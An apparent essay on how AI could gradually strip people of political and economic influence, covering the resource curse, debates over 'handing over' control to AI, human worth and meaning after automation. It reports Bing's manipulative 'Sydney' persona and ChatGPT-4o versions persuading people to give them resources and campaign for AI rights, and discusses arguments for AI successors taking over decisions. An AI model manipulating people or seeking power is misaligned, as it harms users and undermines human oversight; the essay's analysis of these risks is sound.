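Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. News stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can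 now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and this part of the argument is the most speculative, because an idea that circulates only among machines can't hurt anyone until a machine acts on it or persuades a person.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly's argument that rulers became more responsive because they needed people's labour, taxes and military service. They add that even autocrats need some popular support, and that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their governments invested in educating workers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and could also use AI to help shape their opinions.

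Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. Making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough, because competition would still push owners to replace people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war or a chip shortage could interrupt it, but that would help people regain influence only if employers needed them again. Governments can also stop competition from forcing everyone to follow their rivals. Nineteenth-century factory owners who refused to employ young children risked losing business to rivals who did, until Parliament restricted the practice for everyone. Such laws are harder to agree on when the rivals are countries.

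### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compared the effects of AGI to the resource curse, the tendency of some resource-rich countries to be badly governed. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago wrote that AGI would displace people, just as coal displaced wood as the fuel of civilisation. He argued that AGI, like oil, would take enormous wealth to develop, and that the few companies and states controlling it would not need to rely on people for revenue.

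Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Countries with oil may differ from others in many ways, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and started collecting the profits. If they are right, AI revenue would be most dangerous to democracy when it goes directly to rulers.

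Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a democracy for decades when companies found large oil fields there in 1969. It saved much of the revenue in a public fund now worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 per resident, and a rule limits how much the government can spend each year. So strong institutions can survive sudden wealth, at least if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway is weaker evidence about AI, because its government still depends heavily on people who work and pay tax.

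Qatar comes closer to a state that doesn't need its citizens' labour. Only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and foreign workers do most of the work. Citizens pay no income tax and receive free schooling and health care, so a government may look after people whose work it could replace. But they have little political power, and the foreign workers Qatar does need have far fewer rights. In Kuwait, another rich oil state with generous benefits, the emir dissolved the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. People's comfort is therefore a poor guide to their political influence.

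### What the history of the vote supports

Being needed does not by itself win people rights. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people, who had no political rights. Workers gain influence when they can withhold their work, which takes freedom and organisation, and even then they may wait a long time. In 1842, more than 3 million people signed a petition asking the British Parliament for the vote, and strikes spread through the industrial districts. Parliament refused, and many working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867.

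The link between war and voting rights is also uneven. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, and men who had served could vote from the age of 19. The same law gave it to many women over 30, but most of the women who had made munitions were too young to qualify. French women also did essential war work but did not get the vote until 1944. New Zealand's women had won the vote in 1893 without a mass war.

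The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that Western elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. If they are right, people without jobs could still have political influence, because they can riot too. But rulers have needed other people to put down revolts. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to suppress the crowds joined them instead, and the tsar fell within days. A ruler with reliable robot soldiers would not face that risk. On this account, automating the army and the police would threaten ordinary people's influence more than automating offices would.

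### Ownership, votes and law

Many people already live well without working. Retired people receive some of the largest payments that rich democracies make, partly because they vote in large numbers and partly because workers expect to grow old themselves. If AI took most jobs, most voters would rely on public support. They could easily win elections, but the governments they elected would have to be able to tax companies that might be richer than the state and able to move abroad.

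Law can also protect people who have no economic power, as long as somebody enforces it. Nazi Germany is an extreme example of what can happen when nobody does. Its propaganda presented disabled people as a burden on workers, and in 1940 and 1941 its officials murdered about 70,000 patients in gas chambers. By then the government had destroyed the independent courts and parliament that might have stopped the killing.

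Ownership is the most direct substitute for wages, since shareholders can influence a company without working there. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than dividends from a public fund, though people who were short of money might sell them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but they don't own shares in the fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Ownership would also give people less power if AI systems could own property, so Harari's question about recognising AIs as legal persons matters here.

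All these protections are easier to set up while employers and governments still need people, because workers can strike for these protections. Norway built its democracy before it had oil money. People who wait until they have lost their jobs to ask for a share in AI will have less to offer in return.

### Changing institutions in time

How long people have before their labour is no longer needed depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon the effects are felt. They reject the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They also don't treat today's professions and rules as fixed, since protecting them for their own sake can block useful changes.

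Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how regulators could make testing faster, instead of either ignoring the trials or treating them as the end of the discussion. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They favour many defences against AI's risks and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected.

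Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that people will lose their influence suddenly. It is a weaker answer to *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument doesn't depend on speed. People would have more time to act, but the replacement of workers could still weaken their influence over several decades. The delay will also vary between industries, since software companies have reorganised their work around AI within about two years. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) goes further and denies that AGI promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If governments always need human officials, those officials will keep some power to refuse orders.

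### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In autumn 2026, people who build AI began to argue publicly about whether they were planning to give up control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He urged listeners to reject this "silent consensus", which he said rested on a belief that the outcome was inevitable, not that it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a person at a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule everyone. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

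In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. On 22 November, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

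Neither man named Anthropic, but Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that they were reacting to a common view inside the company. People familiar with its internal discussions said some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It is unclear from these anonymous accounts how many employees hold this view. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has disavowed it.

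Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people.

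Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that does tasks for them, in a reply printed in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He opposed government by AI, as he opposed autocracy, because he thought people should not give up self-determination even for better decisions. He had mixed views on AI doing tasks such as driving, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He thought society might want limits on AI that builds its own successors, and might slow some uses to protect jobs. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

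The distinction makes Amodei's position much clearer than the slogans do. But an AI that does separate tasks, such as assessing benefit claims, drafting laws and advising ministers, can end up governing, because elected officials who can't follow its reasoning may approve whatever it proposes. Amodei also wants consumers to settle some of these questions through their choices, but consumers without incomes have few choices.

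In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi argues that the laboratories have no better plan than a handover, and that the only acceptable alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. He describes computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI. The proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, and thezvi says Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

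### What control would mean in practice

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

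Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

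The people in this dispute use "control" for different things, and people could lose each of them in a different way:

| Who | What people should keep | How they could still lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Political decisions, made democratically | Officials approve advice that they can't assess |
| Altman and Wang | Agency over the future, with no handover of society | The terms are too vague for anyone to say when it has happened |
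| Burnham | The ability to notice faults and step in | Stopping a system becomes too costly |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The power to command resources and affect outcomes | Institutions stop needing people |

A compact also needs other governments to sign it. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the G20 for one at its 2025 Johannesburg summit and wanted people to keep ultimate responsibility for decisions (The Telegraph India, *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*). President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Burnham hopes for agreement at the summit in November 2027. If METR's trend continues, AI will by then be able to finish tasks about ten times as long as it can now.

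None of the four aims deals with who owns AI or how people without jobs would keep their bargaining power. A government could meet all four, with every AI system open to inspection and easy to switch off, while its citizens came to depend on payments they had no way to defend. Preventing this would require laws on ownership, taxation and the automation of the army and police.

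## Values, worth and a good life without superiority

Laws on ownership, taxation and armies could leave people with power over AI, but people would still have to decide what to use that power for. Harari's advice to invest in values is a way to prepare for that decision. It depends on the assumption that greater computing power can't determine which goals people should pursue. This is true of calculation, but it is less clear that reasoning can't help people choose their goals.

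### Why calculation doesn't choose ends

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason can show people how to get what they want but can't tell them what to want. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips became more intelligent, it would simply get better at making paperclips. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and doesn't predict that real systems will have strange goals. Developers train those systems on human writing and try to give them human values.

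Population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people, gives an example. Totalists add up everyone's welfare and prefer the larger sum. Critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold, so they subtract the threshold from each person's welfare before adding. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a government can bring about one of two futures:

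| Theory | 10 billion people with welfare of 100 each | 10 trillion people with welfare of 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Critical level of 5 | 950 billion | −40 trillion |

A superintelligence would get the same answers to these sums as a pocket calculator, and the government would still have to decide which row to follow.

People also need to know what they want before they can direct a powerful system. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly, even if it obeyed. If ants could give people orders, they might ask for sugar, because no ant could think of asking for a nature reserve. People may be just as bad at imagining the best things a superintelligence could do for them.

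People's wants may also change while the system serves them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that AI can persuade people as well as respond to them, so it can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. People who have already thought about what matters to them are more likely to notice this, which is a good reason to take Harari's advice whether or not machines overtake people at everything else.

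### Could a better reasoner choose better ends?

Choosing between the rows of the table involves reasoning as well as taste. A philosopher can object that a critical level of 5 makes it bad to add someone with a welfare of 4, whose life is worth living. Another can object that totalism ranks a vast population with barely tolerable lives above a smaller one that is flourishing. AI may become better than people at finding and weighing such implications.

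Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, better informed and quick enough to manage very rapid change. People have a poor moral record, since nearly every past society practised some form of oppression that its members thought normal. It would be surprising if ours had made no serious moral mistakes.

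Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without a handover would have less than 1% of the value of the best one. That figure is the product of two guesses, each under 10%, so it shows how strongly the author holds this view, not how much is at stake.

The proposal is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, since Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand power only to AIs built to care about morality. Those AIs would first have to show that they aren't secretly pursuing other goals, that they are good at philosophy and that their preferences are stable. They would also have to stay open to changing their values, be far more intelligent than people, and have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company.

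Skill at philosophy is the hardest of these conditions to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests, then asking the AI itself whether its conclusions are objective truths. But high ratings for an AI's moral advice can reflect persuasive writing as much as good judgement. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some versions of ChatGPT-4o persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, although few people would want that model to run the world. People therefore need practice in moral argument to judge an AI's ethics, much as doctors must still be able to diagnose patients to check an AI's diagnoses.

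Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if there are no objective moral truths, the AI should act like a parliament in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after careful reflection. People's values would then decide the outcome, so they would still have reason to work out what those values are.

### Giving advice and having authority

Even if an AI gave better moral advice than people do, it wouldn't follow that the AI should decide, just as a doctor's greater knowledge doesn't entitle her to operate on a patient who refuses. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy".

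Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument for sometimes taking that step. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that people have reason to accept an authority if they would act more wisely by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. Most people accept air traffic control on these grounds. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Plausible examples are a person's choice of whom to marry and a nation's choice of how to govern itself. The second is roughly the limit Amodei set.

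Bentham's Bulldog doubts that self-government has much value in itself, noting that voters already hand most decisions to representatives and that few people object to children having no vote. But voters can dismiss their representatives and children gain the vote when they grow up, whereas none of the conditions on Bentham's Bulldog's list would let people take power back from AIs that had met them all.

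The essay also argues that digital minds, if they can feel, may one day vastly outnumber people, and that a political system run by people might ignore their suffering. Bentham's Bulldog would therefore give AIs political rights, perhaps while leaving the solar system under human control. Concern for digital minds is reasonable, but if AIs could vote, a company that can copy an AI in minutes could create a majority of voters. Laws against cruelty to digital minds would protect them without this risk.

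### Where human worth comes from

The idea that human worth depends on what people do best often goes back to Aristotle's function argument, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*:

1. The good of anything that has a function lies in performing it well. A flute player's good, as a flute player, is to play the flute well.
2. People have a function too.
3. It can't be growth, which plants share, or perception, which horses and oxen share. What remains is a life guided by reason.
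4. So a good human life is an active life of reasoning well.

Although a machine that reasons seems to undermine the third step, Aristotle was looking for the activity that suits people, and he didn't require them to be the best at it. He already believed that the gods reason better than people. He thought they spent their lives in contemplation, and that people were happiest when they did the same. His argument is also about how well a life goes, not how much the person living it is worth.

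Later thinkers often treated reason as proof of superiority. Schneider, in *Humanity without superiority*, considers this dangerous and draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who showed how colonial societies used claims of superiority to decide whom to count as human. He also recalls Augustine's advice to Christians not to stake their faith on one reading of scripture, in case a new discovery refuted it. Many English-speaking Christians in the nineteenth century had treated the intricacy of nature as proof that God had made it directly, and some lost their faith after reading Darwin. Anyone who bases human worth on superior intelligence takes a similar risk.

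Immanuel Kant offered a safer foundation for human worth in 1785. He argued that anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a person has dignity and can't be replaced. He thought dignity comes from having the capacity to act on principles one recognises as binding, not from using it better than others do. People would therefore keep their dignity, though a superintelligence might have it too. The main difficulty is that newborn babies and people with advanced dementia lack this capacity, yet nearly everyone thinks they matter just as much.

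Religious accounts of dignity avoid this difficulty. According to LaPresse (2026), Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, describes humanity as a gift from God that no machine can replace "in its splendour". On this view, everyone has dignity, whatever they can do, but it won't persuade people who don't believe in God.

Schneider prefers to start from relationships. He notes that in the Confucian tradition, people have value through their roles, such as parent, teacher or friend. He adds that people also matter to themselves, and that a machine's greater intelligence cannot change that fact. This explains why people keep their worth when machines outperform them, but it doesn't by itself give a powerful stranger a reason to care about them. The stranger would also have to accept that if his own life matters because it matters to him, other people's lives matter for the same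 reason, which is close to Kant's view.

The mathematician Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, a claim about the algebraic structures called groups, when AI solved it. His team was making about one breakthrough a year when OpenAI published its results in October 2026. According to Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026), he compared the work to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, until a trillion-dollar company dynamited the site, handed over the bones and drove off.

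On Aristotle's view, Zaremsky spent those years reasoning well and can continue to do so. On Kant's view, his dignity is unchanged. He is still a teacher and colleague, although he may no longer be the person others consult about that conjecture. No theory that seems plausible on examination implies that he is worth less than he was in September. This is unlikely to console him much, because he has lost a purpose.

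### The objection to "superhuman"

Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" because it implies that solving problems quickly is what makes someone human. At a machine-learning conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who warns about losing control to superhuman AI, how a system without empathy or moral intelligence could deserve the label. She shares his concern about putting powerful, unpredictable AI in charge of weapons or critical infrastructure. But she thinks he can make that case without the word, and that using it leads people to value their own agency less.

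She was writing in 2024, and part of her complaint was that AI products then were nowhere near human. AI has since overtaken people in many more fields, but her point about the word still holds. A hydraulic press is stronger than hundreds of people put together, and nobody considers it a higher form of life. OpenAI's model was better than Zaremsky at proving the conjecture, but calling it a superior mathematician is misleading if that means it has a richer mathematical life.

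However, Vallor bases much of her contrast between people and machines on consciousness. If researchers found good evidence that AIs are conscious, anyone who had relied on that contrast to defend human worth would be in the same position as the Christians who lost their faith because of Darwin.

### Welcoming AI as a successor

Some people accept that AI may become superior and think it should inherit the world. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events on how to create a "worthy successor", which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes as an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Faggella believes people have a moral duty to bring about a higher form of life and then step aside. The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, said on Faggella's interview series, The Trajectory, that humanity is a stepping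 stone to minds that will design their own successors. He thought losing the chance of a far more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species.

Most people think a person matters more than a mouse, partly because a person has a richer mind. Faggella imagines a being as far above people as people are above rodents. If richer minds matter more, it seems such a being should matter more than people do.

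A Kantian would reply that worth doesn't keep rising with ability, so a genius doesn't matter more than anyone else. But even someone who ranks AI above people needn't accept that it should replace them, just as nobody thinks Zaremsky should give up his house to a better mathematician. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once held the successor view, calls the step from "superior" to "must take over" a non sequitur, because people try to preserve many forms of life that they consider beneath them.

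Shapiro also thinks replacement is unlikely because nobody would invest in it. This argument is less convincing, since people could lose their place through many small decisions without anyone funding replacement itself.

Uncertainty about whether the successors would be conscious is an even better reason to refuse. If they felt nothing, replacing people with them might destroy everything of value, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Waiting would lose very little by comparison. If a successor civilisation could last a billion years, spending a century to find out whether its members are conscious would take one ten-millionth of that time.

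Kulveit makes a related case for delay. He thinks individuals and societies could still become far wiser. In his view, a wiser humanity might choose some kind of handover, but that wouldn't justify the kind that companies racing each other are likely to produce. Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power, expressed a similar view in another interview for The Trajectory. He hoped for a wiser civilisation that uses AI as a tool for clearer thinking.

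Kulveit's essay is mainly about why the successor view spreads. People who build AI know that it may be dangerous, and the view lets them see themselves as heroes. That may be true, but one reader objected that people could explain away concern about AI safety the same way. A belief can be both comforting and correct, so the case against the successor view has to rest on the replies about consciousness and legitimacy.

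### Meaning after the problem is solved

Zaremsky's loss is the kind that writers on meaning try to address. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but they agree to use clubs for the challenge. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need and all scientific questions have answers, and argued that people there would spend their time playing games.

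Zaremsky could treat the conjecture this way by refusing to read OpenAI's proof and continuing to look for his own. His research would then be a game in Suits's sense. Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reported that the Fields medallist Richard Borcherds, who says AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does, expects mathematics to survive as chess has. The essay describes its writer's excitement at solving a school puzzle with six matchsticks, and says it didn't matter whether anyone had solved it before.

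But a solved problem stays solved, whereas people can play chess again, and Tao said that nobody can unhear a spoiler. Zaremsky also wanted to find out something that no one knew, which he can't do by searching privately for a known result. Suits recognized this problem near the end of his book, where the Grasshopper has a vision of people who learn that they have only been playing games and decide that their lives aren't worth living.

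In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher describes this loss as a threat to achievement. A result is a person's achievement only if it comes from that person's effort and skill, and automation breaks that link. If AI cures a disease, patients benefit as much as if a doctor had cured it, but no person has achieved the cure. Danaher thinks people should turn to games and other chosen pursuits, where effort still produces the result, even though the results matter less to the world.

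On this account, Zaremsky has lost the achievement of settling the conjecture but keeps the partial results he had proved, since those came from his own work. Younger mathematicians have lost more. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, told colleagues that she grieved more for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem than for the answer. Danaher's remedy would give her other difficult things to do, but it couldn't give her the sense of contributing something that others need.

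*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) offers mathematicians a better answer. Collas argues that theorems and proofs were always by-products of their work, and that the real product is human understanding. If he is right, Zaremsky still has work to do, because someone has to understand why the conjecture is true or false, and a machine can't do that for him.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) raises a difficulty even for this answer. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the work, from deep redundancy, in which they also make most leisure pointless. A pill might keep people as fit as daily exercise does, and technology might one day put an understanding of group theory into someone's brain. Zaremsky would then have no practical reason to study. Collas's answer works in the shallow case, which is the one mathematicians face now. Deep redundancy would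 require technology that doesn't exist, and attempts to transfer skills between brains face serious obstacles.

Bostrom thinks people in such a world could still have great pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and goals they set themselves. They would also have some purposes that only they could fulfil, because of other people's wishes or shared traditions. If a student wants Zaremsky himself to explain the proof, no machine can satisfy that wish. This purpose is smaller than the one he had, but it doesn't depend on his being better than a machine.

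The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects the opposite problem. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, he predicted that people would be "drenched in meaning" for a long time, to the point of exhaustion. He thinks they will have to rebuild every institution, and that this will take far longer than a year or two, since electrifying the United States took 40 years. He works harder because of AI, and thinks an 18-year-old would have to work harder still to avoid falling behind. He expects more leisure to come, but probably late in life, after years of intense effort. He also expects people to compete with AI by doing things that audiences want from a person, and has been giving about two and a half times as many talks in person since GPT-4 appeared.

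Mathematicians have been busy since October. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week, and Tristan Humbert spent a morning redrafting the research plan for his job applications. Neither seems to have found this meaningful. Being busy with something important can give life meaning if people choose it, or at least believe in it, but rushing to keep up often feels like it does the opposite. Cowen's prediction is more convincing for people who design the new institutions than for those who have to adapt to them. It also covers only the transition, so Cowen could be right about the next twenty years and Bostrom about what follows.

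### What individuals can't protect alone

People can preserve some values only by agreeing to protect them. Investing in himself might help Zaremsky decide what to do next, but it couldn't have kept his problem open, because once anyone solves a problem, it is solved for everyone. Similarly, one passenger who values silence can't make a railway carriage quiet.

Competition makes such agreements hard to reach. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, spending millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. A company that held back out of respect for mathematicians would have lost the credit, and someone else would have solved the problem anyway.

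Mathematicians have therefore acted together. In June 2026, more than a dozen researchers from 15 universities urged colleagues to agree on rules for transparency, attribution and peer review, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. The open letter from Fields medallists followed, and OpenAI has since helped to assemble an independent group of leading mathematicians to advise it. Advice doesn't bind a company, though. AI companies could go further and agree, for example, to avoid for a few years any problem that a doctoral student is working on. That would do little harm in pure mathematics, where few people are waiting for the answers, but delaying a cancer treatment so that a scientist could have the satisfaction of finding it would be indefensible.

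Ruan notes that jobs give people structure, identity, company, skills and bargaining power as well as a wage, and that replacing the wage doesn't replace the rest. She argues that whether abundance leads to good lives depends on institutions, and that gains in one area shouldn't excuse letting people fall below a minimum in another. By that standard, greater wealth wouldn't make up for people having no say in their society.

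Harari's advice is useful preparation for politics because people who have thought carefully about what makes life good can argue better for such institutions. But someone who followed it by meditating and leaving the decisions to others could lose what she valued because she had no way to protect it.
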